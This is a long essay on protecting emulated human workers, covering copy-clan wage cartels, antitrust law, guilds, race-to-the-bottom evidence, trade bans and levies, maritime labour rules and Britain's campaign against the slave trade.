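Suppose two equally able clans supply a million contract lawyers between them and agree to raise the wage to $20 a day. If hardware costs $10 a day per lawyer, each clan earns $5 million a day after that cost. If one drops to $19 and copies itself to fill every job, it earns $9 million and the other earns nothing. If both charge $19, each earns $4.5 million. Each clan does better at $19 whether the other charges $20 or $19, and they have the same reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $10.

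But the clans deal with each other every day, so the victim can retaliate. Suppose it responds to undercutting by charging $10 from then on. If money doubles every month and the market stays the same size, the cheat comes out ahead only if the victim takes more than 35 days to respond, which emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as about 96 years. An open price cut between two clans would therefore fail, though a secret discount might not. Agreements get more fragile as more clans join. Among a thousand equal clans, a cheat comes out ahead if nobody responds for about 70 minutes.

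An agreement also achieves little if it leaves out a clan that is nearly as good. Hanson calculates that if the best two clans cooperated fully and the third didn't, the best clan could take 30 extra minutes of leisure a day instead of 20, and the second-best could take 10 instead of none.

### Deserters and competition law

A cartel can also lose its own members. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that clans need binding contracts, because clans without them could not recover the cost of training and would go bankrupt. A commenter objected that an emulation who must choose between ending and a low wage will take the low wage, whatever her contract says. Her copies would then found a new clan, and the old clan's extra pay would disappear. Hanson replied that the contract would be enforced, but did not explain how. The deserter keeps the clan's training without paying for it, so she can undercut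 the clan. Guaranteed slow-speed retirement would weaken her motive to desert, because losing a job would no longer mean ending.

A court could stop her by fining whoever hired her, but only if the clan's agreement is legal. Under American competition law, its legality would depend heavily on whether a clan counts as one person or many, the question Hughes could not settle. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they are one enterprise. If a clan counted as one enterprise, it could set its members' wages as it liked.

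If copies count as separate people, as a living-standard floor seems to require, they would usually violate antitrust law by agreeing on a price. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington trial lawyers who jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. Labor unions have an exemption, but the lawyers were self-employed and could not use it. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, one source of the exemption, "the labor of a human being" is not a commodity, so a judge would have to decide whether an emulation is a human being. A legislature that wanted clans to bargain for their members would do better to pass a separate exemption.

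### What happened to the guilds

Europe's craft guilds tried to keep up the incomes of people with a particular skill, as copy clans might, by controlling who could practice a trade in a given place. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, draws on 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies over nine centuries. She concludes that guilds enriched their members by keeping out competitors and shared the profits with rulers who enforced their privileges.

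Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* gives examples of this enforcement. In 1662 a Bohemian court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. In 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter about a maidservant's yearly wage for employing a female servant to weave. Guilds also spent heavily on politics. Every year from 1598 to 1760, one German weavers' guild spent as much on lobbying and outside disputes as a master earned in 115 days.

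After about 1500, trade and industry in England and the Low Countries moved to the countryside, where no town could fully enforce its guild's rules, and the guilds weakened. Guilds in most of the rest of Europe also faced rural competitors, but they persuaded governments to protect them, and many survived until the late eighteenth or early nineteenth century. This suggests that guilds could not hold out for long against outsiders without state protection.

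Some historians see guilds more favorably. According to *The Trouble with Guilds*, defenders of guilds argued that they upheld quality, passed on skills and encouraged new technology. If so, guilds might have lasted because they were useful. Some scholars have also doubted that guild privileges had much effect, since people often evaded them. Ogilvie replies that people would not have paid so much to get around rules that didn't matter. In 1706, unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were paying guild officials bribes worth one to two years of a journeyman's wages.

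In a review of Ogilvie's *The European Guilds*, the historian Jan de Vries (2019) questions whether such a mixture of rules, events and complaints can settle how guilds behaved. He also calls it premature to credit weak guilds with the faster growth of northwestern Europe, which differed from the rest of the continent in many other ways. This second objection also applies to the comparison above, since those differences may help explain why the guilds declined there. Even without that comparison, the court cases show that guilds regularly needed public authorities to punish outsiders.

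If a clan holds all of its members' files, nobody else can hire copies of them. Guilds lacked this advantage because they could not stop outsiders from learning to weave, and Ogilvie reports that many black-market workers were as skilled as guild members. But a clan of lawyers would still face competition from other clans that practice law, as guilds did from rural weavers. A single stolen file would also do far more damage than a single unlicensed weaver.

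A copy clan may need less help from a state to look after its members than to keep wages up. In *The Clan and the City*, Greif and Tabellini (2012) describe the clan as the main unit of cooperation in China over the last thousand years and stress the moral commitment that clan members feel toward one another. A copy clan could plausibly rely on similar commitment to run a pension fund or a file archive.

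### Clans whose members accept deletion

A clan would not need courts to prevent desertion if its members never wanted to desert. Shulman sees this as one advantage of superorganisms. Such a clan could test copies in staged situations, inspect their software for signs of disloyalty and replace each one with a fresh copy before its values had time to drift. The profit from limiting its own numbers could pay for experiments.

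Shulman thinks some people already have suitable values. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she would die. Shulman concedes that this question is about a person's later copies, not copies who exist alongside her.

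Superorganisms would defeat protective clans by outbidding them for hardware. Suppose a protective clan's workers can just afford $10 a day to rent each computer, and a superorganism gets 20 percent more work out of the same machine. The superorganism can pay $12. Once it has bid the rent up to $12, the protective clan has to drop its protections or shut down members who can't pay.

A superorganism's lead in output over another clan would depend on what the other clan protects. A clan that pauses or archives its spurs saves nearly as much as one that deletes them, because storage is so cheap, but its members must accept a pause that may never end. A clan that gives every spur hours of leisure, or refuses to run experiments that damage its members, falls further behind.

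Recruiting only people who accept deletion also means choosing founders from a smaller group. If one person in ten would accept it, and acceptance is unrelated to ability, Hanson's bell curve implies that the best founder in this group would be about 8 percent less productive than the best founder overall. If only one in a thousand would, she would be about a quarter less productive. A threefold saving would more than make up for this loss, but the small saving from deleting spurs instead of storing them would not.

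Hanson replied to Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that contracts, property rights and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply than shared values. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that the copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay to live. People who accept such terms calmly should be easier to find than people devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent theft by other clans, so applying those rights within a clan would add little expense.

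Hanson also doubts that a clan could keep its members' values the same without losing something else. If every worker is a brief copy of one central emulation, nobody specializes for long, and there may be no way to merge what different copies have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Pushing human minds toward perfect team loyalty might also make them less agile. He accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate a bit better than other workers, but sees no reason to think this advantage would extend to a whole civilization.

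Hanson's alternative is a good reply to the claims that only superorganisms could collect these gains and that they would grow to rule the world. It does much less for a clan that wants to protect its members. A copy whose contract ends its life when the money runs out is no better off than one who accepts deletion out of loyalty, and a clan that offers such contracts can still outbid one that goes on supporting its members. The alternative also relies on courts, which Shulman expected to struggle because emulated labor would make up such a large share of business costs that the incentive for piracy would be unprecedented.

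### Who protects a member from her clan?

A clan can also harm its own members. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that clans are a best case for member control because their members are so alike. A commenter replied with the example of a new technology that every member needs to learn. The most efficient plan might be for one member to learn it, and for the clan to turn off all the others and replace them with copies of that member. Members with an ordinary wish to go on living would vote against this, so the commenter expected the most efficient clans not to give everyone an equal say. Being alike helps when a decision affects all members equally, but under this plan only one of them would continue.

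A founder who is about to become a thousand copies might agree in advance to an experiment that damages ten of them and makes the others 10 percent more productive, since each copy has only a 1 percent chance of being harmed. The ten harmed copies would probably not feel that their clan had protected them.

Guilds looked after their masters, often at the expense of their workers. Ogilvie calls them employers' clubs that held wages down, and reports that they blacklisted strike leaders. Long-lived members who control a clan's files and funds could treat its short-lived spurs the same way.

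An essay on clan rule in Cato Unbound argues that people have to claim their freedom through the state as well as against it. For an emulation, the most important freedom would be the right to leave. But a member who left, copied herself and sold the clan's skill would destroy its wage agreement. A law could let every member leave with a share of the retirement fund, but allow the clan to bar her from its trade for a fixed number of subjective years. She would lose her best way of earning a living, so her share would have to be large enough to keep her running until she had learned another trade.

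## Do human labor standards race to the bottom?

A copy clan would need courts to stop deserters. A minimum living standard needs a government that keeps enforcing it while other governments offer employers cheaper terms. Human governments have long faced that pressure. The French statesman Jacques Necker outlined the idea of a race to the bottom in 1788, according to *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022). Researchers could not test it properly until the mid-2000s, when they had yearly scores of how well most countries respected workers' rights.

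A full race to the bottom requires employers to favor places with weaker protections and governments to cut their own protections in response to one another. Researchers have found some evidence of both, but it is weaker than popular accounts suggest.

### Do employers seek out weak protections?

In *A race to the bottom?*, Olney (2013) found that foreign investment in a country rises when its government relaxes employment protection, the rules on dismissing workers. He compared 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and measured investment by the sales of American firms' local affiliates. The effect was larger for the kinds of investment that can move most easily. He also found that countries were undercutting one another's rules.

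Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, ran a similar test on investment from all sources into 51 countries between 1985 and 2015. Loosening dismissal rules by 1 percent on an OECD scale was associated with about 1.2 percent more foreign investment the next year. The link held mainly among the 24 countries that had joined the OECD by 1985 and may not apply to the others.

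For foreign investment, the evidence from poorer countries points the other way. Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that received more foreign investment tended to have stronger union rights, while those that traded more tended to have weaker ones. Multinationals may bring better practices, or may prefer places with skilled workers and a reputation that won't embarrass them with customers. This doesn't contradict Olney's result, since a firm can tolerate the right to form a union and still avoid places where dismissing workers is expensive.

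Strict rules can also keep firms from leaving. Dewit, Görg and Temouri (2018), in *Employment Protection and Firm Relocation*, found that tougher dismissal rules discourage firms in OECD countries from moving work abroad by making it expensive to leave. Large firms and labor-intensive firms are the most inclined to move, but they also face the highest cost of doing so.

### Do governments follow one another down?

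Governments could race to lower labor standards even if investors didn't care about them, as long as politicians believed investors did. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, therefore tested whether one country's standards depend on those of others, rather than looking at where investment went. They used an index that Mosley and Uno had built from reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization and a union federation. It covers 37 kinds of violation of the rights to organize, bargain and strike, with separate scores for the laws and for what happens in practice.

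For 148 countries between 1985 and 2002, their main estimate has the form

R = 0.41 × A + other influences

where R is a country's score and A is the average score of all the other countries, with larger economies counting for more. If every other country's score fell by one point, this country's would fall by 0.41 points. A typical fall in A (one standard deviation, or 2.4 points) would lower the average country's score by 3.8 percent.

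A coefficient below 1 means that each round of cuts is smaller than the one before. Suppose a shock lowers every country's score by one point. Countries then react to each other's cuts, which brings the total fall that year to 1/(1 − 0.41), or about 1.7 points. The eventual fall would be larger because standards persist from year to year, but the estimate doesn't imply that they fall to zero.

Other countries' standards influenced a country's labor practices more clearly than its labor laws. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments pass worker-friendly laws to look good and then compete for investment by not enforcing them. The race was strongest among countries that already had weak standards. In the weaker half of the sample, a typical fall in other countries' scores lowered a country's own score by 5.1 percent. In the stronger half, only practices responded, and only by 0.8 percent.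 The journal version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), covers 135 countries and reaches the same conclusions.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the estimate assumes that standards followed a steady trend over time. When Davies and Vadlamannati allowed each year its own average instead, the sign reversed, and countries appeared to raise their standards when others cut theirs. They give a reasonable explanation of why that version is biased, but a result that changes sign with a technical choice is not very solid. Second, a positive coefficient shows only that countries' standards move together. Davies and Vadlamannati inferred a race to the bottom because scores were falling on average.

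Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tried to fix the second problem by looking only at cases in which labor rights in competing countries had worsened since the year before. They also measured competition more carefully. Earlier work had counted countries as rivals if their exports fell into the same very broad categories, one of which includes both cork products and steel. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used narrower categories and gave more weight to rivals that export more, since Cambodia has more reason to watch China than the reverse.

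They found no race to the bottom in either of two samples, one of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other of 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. The estimated effect was 0.004 in the first, with a standard error six times as large, and slightly negative in the second. They also looked for a "regulatory chill", in which governments delay improving standards until their rivals do, and found no sign of one. One of their many alternative tests produced weak evidence of a race, but it used the broad categories they distrust.

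Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's study is the most careful of these, but it covers only competition for export customers and leaves competition for investment to future research. Olney's results, and those of Davies and Vadlamannati, concern investment. So a race to the bottom for export markets looks unlikely, but a modest one for investment, mostly through lax enforcement, remains plausible.

Apart from Olney's, the cross-country studies of governments' behavior all measure union rights, because that is what the available data cover. Janz and Messerschmidt argue that the lack of data on other labor rights has held back the debate. A government could respect unions and still let factories run fourteen-hour shifts. The protections proposed for emulated workers mostly concern hours, pay and treatment, and there is little cross-country evidence on those subjects.

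Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren (2021) built a model in which stronger labor rights can only repel multinational firms. That assumption ought to favor a race to the bottom, but they still found that globalization could raise or lower standards. They point out that people want better labor standards as they get richer. Trade makes countries richer, so governments may choose stricter standards than they would in isolation, provided that workers' incomes rise.

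### Standards that spread upward

Competition sometimes raises standards. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the spread of California's strict car emissions limits to other American states and to Europe. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, and building one clean model was often cheaper than building two. By the 1980s, German firms had already adapted their cars for California. They then joined German environmentalists in lobbying for similar rules at home and across Europe, because they did not want to compete with cheaper, dirtier imports.

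Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, draw three conditions from Vogel's account. The market has to be large, it needs a strong domestic lobby for the rule, and the rule should concern the product rather than how it was made. An inspector can test a car's exhaust at the border but cannot tell from a shirt whether the person who sewed it was free to join a union. World trade rules have also generally given governments less freedom to act on differences in how goods are made.

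Greenhill and colleagues tested whether labor rights spread in this way despite the third condition. For each of 90 developing countries, they calculated the average labor rights of the countries it exported to, weighted by how much it exported to each. Honduras, for example, sent half of its exports to the United States, so US labor rights counted for half of its average. They then checked whether each country's own rights moved toward that average between 1986 and 2002.

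A country's labor laws moved toward those of its export customers. When the average score of its customers' laws was one point higher, its own score was about 0.3 points higher three years later. A country whose customers scored five points higher would gain about 1.5 points, roughly two-thirds of the standard deviation in the sample. The effect on practice was less than half as large, appeared only after three years, and vanished after accounting for worldwide changes from year to year. The paper also notes that a country could move down toward its customers, though it suggests that governments rarely rewrite labor laws to match a laxer customer.

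Davies and Vadlamannati used the same index for almost the same years, so the two studies fit together fairly well. Customers seem to improve labor laws, while competition for investment weakens working conditions in factories.

Huberman and Meissner, in *Riding the Wave of Trade*, found that labor regulation also spread through trade before 1914. European countries that sold one another similar manufactured goods copied one another's rules, partly to keep access to each other's markets. Countries in the Americas exported less distinctive products and felt little pressure to do the same.

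Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, describes a related process she calls the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt European Union rules worldwide without any treaty. Microsoft, for example, offered the main rights in the EU's 2018 privacy law to customers everywhere. In Bradford's account, this happens when a market is large, its regulators can enforce their rules, and its politicians want strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical to treat the strict market differently from the rest, a condition she calls non-divisibility. Most labor rules don't meet this last condition, because a clothing company, for instance, can easily buy from one factory for Europe and another for everyone else.

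Customers can still put pressure on particular firms. In the 1990s, activists accused Nike and other brands of running sweatshops in Indonesia. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compares wages at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries and regions with wages elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. The targeted plants raised real wages substantially. Their profits and investment fell, and small plants became more likely to close, but total employment did not fall significantly.

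The 2004 draft, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, reports that Indonesia also doubled its real minimum wage under American pressure, which raised unskilled workers' real pay by about 25 percent between 1990 and 1996. Textile, clothing and footwear plants that exported or had foreign owners raised pay by a further 10 to 20 percent. Together, the minimum wage and the campaigns raised real pay at the targeted plants by as much as half. The minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by up to 10 percentage points, but the campaigns did not reduce it, because the surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the closures.

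Many plants did not comply with the new minimum wage. The share of plants where production workers' average pay exceeded the minimum fell from about three-quarters in the mid-1980s to about half by 1999. The campaigns had more success because they threatened something well-known brands valued. Greenhill and colleagues also suspect such pressure works better on branded goods.

### Caged farm animals

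The workers in these studies could protest, strike and, in many countries, vote. Farm animals can do none of this, so the laws that protect them show what happens when protection depends entirely on human sympathy.

From 1999, Britain banned sow stalls, narrow crates in which a pregnant pig cannot turn around, but it still allowed imports from farms that used them. Over the following decade the British breeding herd shrank by about 40 percent, while imports grew, many of them from farms that would have been illegal in Britain. A strong pound and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease also contributed to the decline. A partial ban across the EU took effect in 2013.

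California began in a similar way. In 2008 its voters approved a measure that required more space for hens in the state, which alone would have left its egg farmers exposed to cheaper eggs from elsewhere. Two years later the legislature extended the rule to all eggs sold in their shells in California, wherever the hens lived, so hens elsewhere benefited too. Both rules took effect in 2015. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that, even with the sales rule, the state's egg production in mid-2016 was still about 35 percent lower than it would have been without the rules. Egg prices were about 33 percent higher at first, and about 9 percent higher by the end of their study as suppliers adapted.

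Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of California's voters approved in 2018, applies the same method to pork. It bans the sale of most fresh pork in the state unless the mother pig had at least 24 square feet of space. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, but the state produces almost none, so nearly all of the affected farmers live elsewhere and had no vote. Pork producers sued, estimating that compliance would increase the cost of raising a pig by about 9 percent. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023 by five votes to four.

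The dispute continued in July 2025, when the Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, arguing that they raise prices across the country and conflict with federal law. Members of Congress from farming states have also introduced bills that would stop states from setting such conditions on goods from elsewhere.

Proposition 12 regulates how farmers produce pork, so it fails Vogel's third condition, and it works only because California can penalize the seller. It has not become a national standard, because packers can keep compliant pork separate and farmers who sell elsewhere have no need to change. The three states that raise the most pigs, Iowa, Minnesota and North Carolina, have not banned sow stalls. Strict rules are easiest to pass where few people earn a living from the practices they ban, which is a bad sign for emulations in a city whose whole economy depends on their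 work.

Still, millions of people voted to pay more for food so that farm animals would have room to turn around. Emulated workers might receive more sympathy than hens, because they could ask for help in a voter's own language and would remember being human, unless most people agree with Caplan that emulations aren't conscious and so can't suffer.

### What changes when the workers are emulations

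**Labor's share of costs.** Pork producers fought a rule that would raise their costs by 9 percent. Hughes's rule on reserved computing time could raise a firm's costs by about 29 percent, while a retirement fund for long careers would add almost nothing in a fast-growing economy. The human record is therefore a fair guide to how firms would respond to some protections, but it probably understates how strongly they would resist the most expensive ones.

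The reassuring result from Indonesia is the least likely to carry over to an emulation economy. Campaigns there led plants to raise pay by up to half without a clear loss of jobs, but the plants had profits to draw on and were selling into a booming export market. In an emulation economy, competition among copies would already have removed most of those profits. If the elasticity of labor demand is 3, raising labor costs by half would leave only 30 percent of the jobs. An economy that doubled every month would replace the lost jobs in less than two months, but places without the rule would have been doubling too.

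Olney found that the most mobile investment responded most to weak protections, and emulated labor would be more mobile than anything in his data. The exit costs that Dewit and colleagues found would mostly disappear, because an employer could send its emulated staff abroad as files instead of dismissing them and paying what the law requires, as departing employers do today. A government could restore some of the cost by making employers pay into retirement funds before the workers start, so that the money stays in the country when the firm leaves.

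The adjustment in Kamata's figures is also slow, since investors respond over a year and most existing factories stay where they are. In an economy that doubles every month, the same investor preferences could move most of the industry within a few months, because so much of the hardware would be new.

The cross-country studies of union rights cover periods of 17 or 18 years. At today's growth rate, the world economy grows by about 70 percent in that time. No government in these samples saw a rival grow to five times its size because of a labor law, so the finding that exporters did not race to the bottom is weak evidence of what governments would do in that position. It is better evidence about protections that slow growth so little that a rival without them would be only a few percent ahead after two years of monthly doubling.

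Rising incomes would also stop pushing labor standards up in the way Im and McLaren describe. People want better conditions as they become richer, but emulated workers on Malthusian wages would not become richer however fast the economy grew. The pressure would have to come from people whose incomes do rise, such as humans who own capital, much as Californians pushed for better conditions for hens.

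Californians voted in 2008 to give hens more space, and the rule took effect more than six years later. They passed Proposition 12 in November 2018, and the state began fully enforcing it against pork in January 2024. The age of emulations could end before a law on that timetable protected anyone. Emulated officials could write regulations quickly, but a referendum among humans would still take human time, so protections would have to be in force before the first emulations started work.

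The finding that governments compete more through lax enforcement than through weak laws would probably apply even more strongly to emulated workers. Indonesian inspectors could at least visit a factory, but a government that wanted to attract employers could pass strong laws to protect emulated workers and never inspect the computers they run on.

The California effect, in which a large market's strict standards spread to other places, could survive where work is non-divisible in Bradford's sense, meaning that a firm can't practically do it differently for each market. More work might be non-divisible than is now. Suppose a program costs $10 million to write with unprotected workers and $14.3 million under Hughes's rule. If one large market refuses software that unprotected workers wrote, a developer can sell everywhere by writing one version under the rule, which is cheaper than writing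 two versions for $24.3 million. It will do so if the strict market is worth more than the extra $4.3 million, and then customers everywhere will buy software from protected workers. But this only works for goods that a firm makes once and sells many times. A firm that reviews contracts could use rested copies for customers in the strict market and exhausted ones for everybody else.

A few protections could become product rules. Every emulation needs an emulator, the software that runs the model of its brain. A jurisdiction with a large market could require every emulator sold there to save a worker's final state before shutting her down. Storage costs so little that a vendor would probably include the feature in the copies it sold elsewhere too, as carmakers did with cleaner engines. Product rules would work badly for pay or leisure, which depend on how the employer uses the emulator after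 buying it.

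## Could trade rules keep out goods made without the protections?

A government can protect emulated workers only on computers in its own territory, so its residents can still buy cheaper work from places without the protections. The government could ban that work, tax it by the amount its makers saved by not providing the protections, or apply its own rules to every foreign firm that does business within its borders. Governments already use all of these tools against other kinds of undercutting.

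### Banning the goods

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports made wholly or partly with forced labor. Until 2016 it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity, and customs officers seldom enforced it. Officers who suspect a producer of using forced labor can now hold its goods at every US port unless the importer proves that the goods were made without it. They issued three orders to hold goods in June 2026, against a copper company in Serbia and two garment makers in Jordan, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026).

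The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, goes further by having customs presume that anything from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, or from a listed firm, involved forced labor. Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) reports that officers had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.81 billion by early 2026. That is roughly $1.1 billion a year, or about 0.03 percent of U.S. goods imports. Holland & Knight (2026) report 17,651 detentions and 10,959 refusals between October 2024 and April 2026, worth only $295 million. The two counts must use different methods, but the second suggests that most detained shipments never get in.

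Enforcement also varies with officials' priorities. Stops peaked in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, yet CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* found that customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025. An economy that doubles every month would double six times during a six-month lapse in enforcement.

The European Union passed its own ban in 2024. From December 14, 2027, nobody may sell in the EU, or export from it, a product made with forced labor. Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines* (2026) notes that the ban covers firms of every size, including those with no office in the EU. Unlike the Uyghur Act, the regulation requires officials to prove that forced labor was used. The European Commission must do this when the suspected forced labor is outside the EU. Its database of risky products and places was still in development in mid-2026, according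 to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation*.

Goods that one country refuses can go to another. The US trade representative investigated 60 economies, which supply 99 percent of American imports, and concluded that 54 had no effective ban on forced-labor goods and that the other six did not enforce theirs. In July 2026 the USTR (2026) put tariffs on all 60. The rate is 12.5 percent, or 10 percent for economies that have a full or partial ban or have promised one, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR to Implement Tariffs in Section 301 Forced Labor Investigations* (2026). Adopting a ban lowers a country's rate by only 2.5 points. The tariff also gives foreign employers no reason to change, because it is the same for a factory that uses forced labor as for one in the same country that doesn't. Small businesses have challenged the tariffs in court, and Murray (2026), in *Trump used foreign labor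 standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say*, reports that they consider the labor standards a pretext.

As written, neither ban would do much for emulated workers. American law defines forced labor as work extracted from a "person" by threats, so a court would first have to decide whether an emulation is a person. And a worker who freely accepts a Malthusian wage isn't doing forced labor.

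### Charging for the difference

The EU's carbon border levy lets the goods in and charges for them. EU producers of steel, cement and a few other materials must hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Since January 2026, importers have owed a matching charge on the emissions behind the same materials. If permits cost €75 and a foreign mill emits two tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, the full charge is €150. If the mill has already paid €40 in carbon taxes at home, the importer owes €110. (The charge starts small, because EU producers still get most of their permits free, and reaches its full level in 2034.)

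An importer who cannot document the emissions pays a charge based on a default figure, which the Commission deliberately sets high. Missing proof therefore costs the importer money instead of stopping the shipment. The deduction for carbon taxes paid in the exporting country also gives that country's government a reason to collect the money itself. In July 2025, Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law to create its own carbon market.

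A similar levy on emulated labor would equal the subjective hours spent on a product times the cost saved per hour. If hardware costs $10 a day, Hughes's rule reserving 30 percent of each worker's computing cycles adds about 18 cents to an hour of work, so the levy on a contract that took ten hours to write would be $1.80. Collecting that on each contract would be impractical, but a tax office could bill large buyers weekly for all their purchases. The EU levy exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tons a year. This excuses about 90 percent of importers, but the levy still covers about 99 percent of the emissions.

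The EU's carbon border levy has two gaps that would be wider in a levy on emulated labor. It protects European steelmakers at home, but when they sell in Brazil they still pay a carbon cost that their rivals don't. It also encourages firms to import finished machines instead of the steel to make them, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to about 180 such products. In an emulation economy, almost all goods would be made with emulated labor, so the levy would have to cover almost all of them from the start.

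A levy suits protections that are mainly a matter of cost, such as leisure, pay and retirement funds. A ban is a better response to torture, because a firm could go on hurting its workers under a levy as long as it paid the fee.

### Inspecting whoever enters

Shipowners can register a ship in almost any country, and many have chosen countries with weak labor rules. The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, removes much of the advantage of doing so. It sets minimum standards for seafarers' contracts, rest, food and medical care, and more than 100 countries have ratified it. These countries may inspect any foreign ship that calls at their ports, and they must not treat ships from non-member countries more favorably than ships from members. Registering with a non-member therefore helps an owner only if the ship can stay out of every member's ports. In the convention's first year,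 European and Canadian port authorities detained 113 ships for breaking it.

Since 2017, ships have also had to carry proof of insurance that covers the crew's food, their journey home and up to four months' wages if the owner abandons them. This is the closest counterpart to a prepaid retirement fund for emulations, and an inspector can check it by reading a certificate. The insurance requirement doesn't always work. The International Transport Workers' Federation counted more than 3,000 abandoned seafarers in 2024. The convention's standards are also modest, since under its rule on rest, countries can allow a 91-hour work week.

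The convention works because a ship brings its workers into port. An emulated worker who runs on a computer inside a jurisdiction is also within its reach, whoever owns her and wherever her employer is based, so the jurisdiction can apply its living-standard floor to her directly. Because of signal delays, a foreign firm that wanted to advise fast local clients in person would have to run its advisers nearby. But a spur that drafts a contract alone can work abroad and send in only the contract.

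### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, when its ships carried about half of the people transported across the Atlantic, and then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' trades. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867 and that about 5,000 British people died in it.

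| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

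(These items add up to 1.95 percent, while the published total is 1.78. The gap is exactly the item for West African exports, which may overlap with the slave trade itself.)

Enforcement was the smallest part of the cost to Britain, and nearly all of the cost was business it gave up, much of it to rivals who kept using slaves. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by almost a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850.

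A country with ordinary growth could bear a loss like Britain's. If a 1.8 percent loss slowed an emulation economy's growth in proportion, a rival that started at the same size and doubled every month would be 35 percent larger after two years. A determined government might still accept a loss of 1.8 percent, which is far smaller than the loss from the cycles rule.

International law let the navy search a foreign vessel in peacetime only if that vessel's government had agreed, so slavers changed flags whenever a new treaty opened theirs to searches. France agreed to searches in 1831 and withdrew in 1845 after a public outcry. The United States did not agree until 1862. Today's port inspectors avoid this problem by inspecting ships in their own harbors, where the flag doesn't matter.

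At their height, the patrols took up over 14 percent of the Royal Navy. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But Kaufmann and Pape put the number shipped across the Atlantic at about 525,000 a decade from 1811 to 1850. Even if every rescue had happened in those forty years, the navy would have freed about one captive for every fourteen shipped.

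The slave trade collapsed when the buyers' governments closed their markets. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships, and by September Brazil had committed to ending imports. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, gives more credit to treaties and the international courts that enforced them. The treaties and courts clearly helped, but slavers could sail under other flags as long as Brazil and Cuba kept buying.

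Kaufmann and Pape also explain why Britain kept paying. The campaign's core supporters belonged to Protestant churches outside the Church of England. After 1832 they made up about a fifth of voters, and their votes could often decide which party governed. These supporters saw slavery as part of a wider corruption in English society that God would punish. If that account is right, sympathy for distant strangers was not enough to sustain the effort. A campaign for emulations in other jurisdictions might last longer if voters believed their own society was at fault for buying the work.

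### Sugar and the limits of the effort

After freeing its own slaves in the 1830s, Britain kept foreign sugar out with a duty that averaged 288 percent of its price, against 72 percent for sugar from the colonies (Absell 2025, *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*). The high duty applied to slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, but also to foreign sugar grown by free workers. Output in the West Indies fell once the former slaves could leave the plantations, and sugar reached its highest price in twenty years. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the protection cost British consumers at least £5 million a year.

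Parliament first tried charging a lower duty, from November 1844, on foreign sugar from countries without slavery, but too little arrived to bring the price down. Critics had already seen how trade could get around the distinction. In June 1844 The Spectator reprinted a forecast that Louisiana would sell Britain at least 50,000 tons of slave-grown sugar, which commercial treaties entitled to the lower rate, while Americans replaced it with slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. Britain's purchases would then have helped Cuban and Brazilian slave plantations even if Britain imported none of their sugar.

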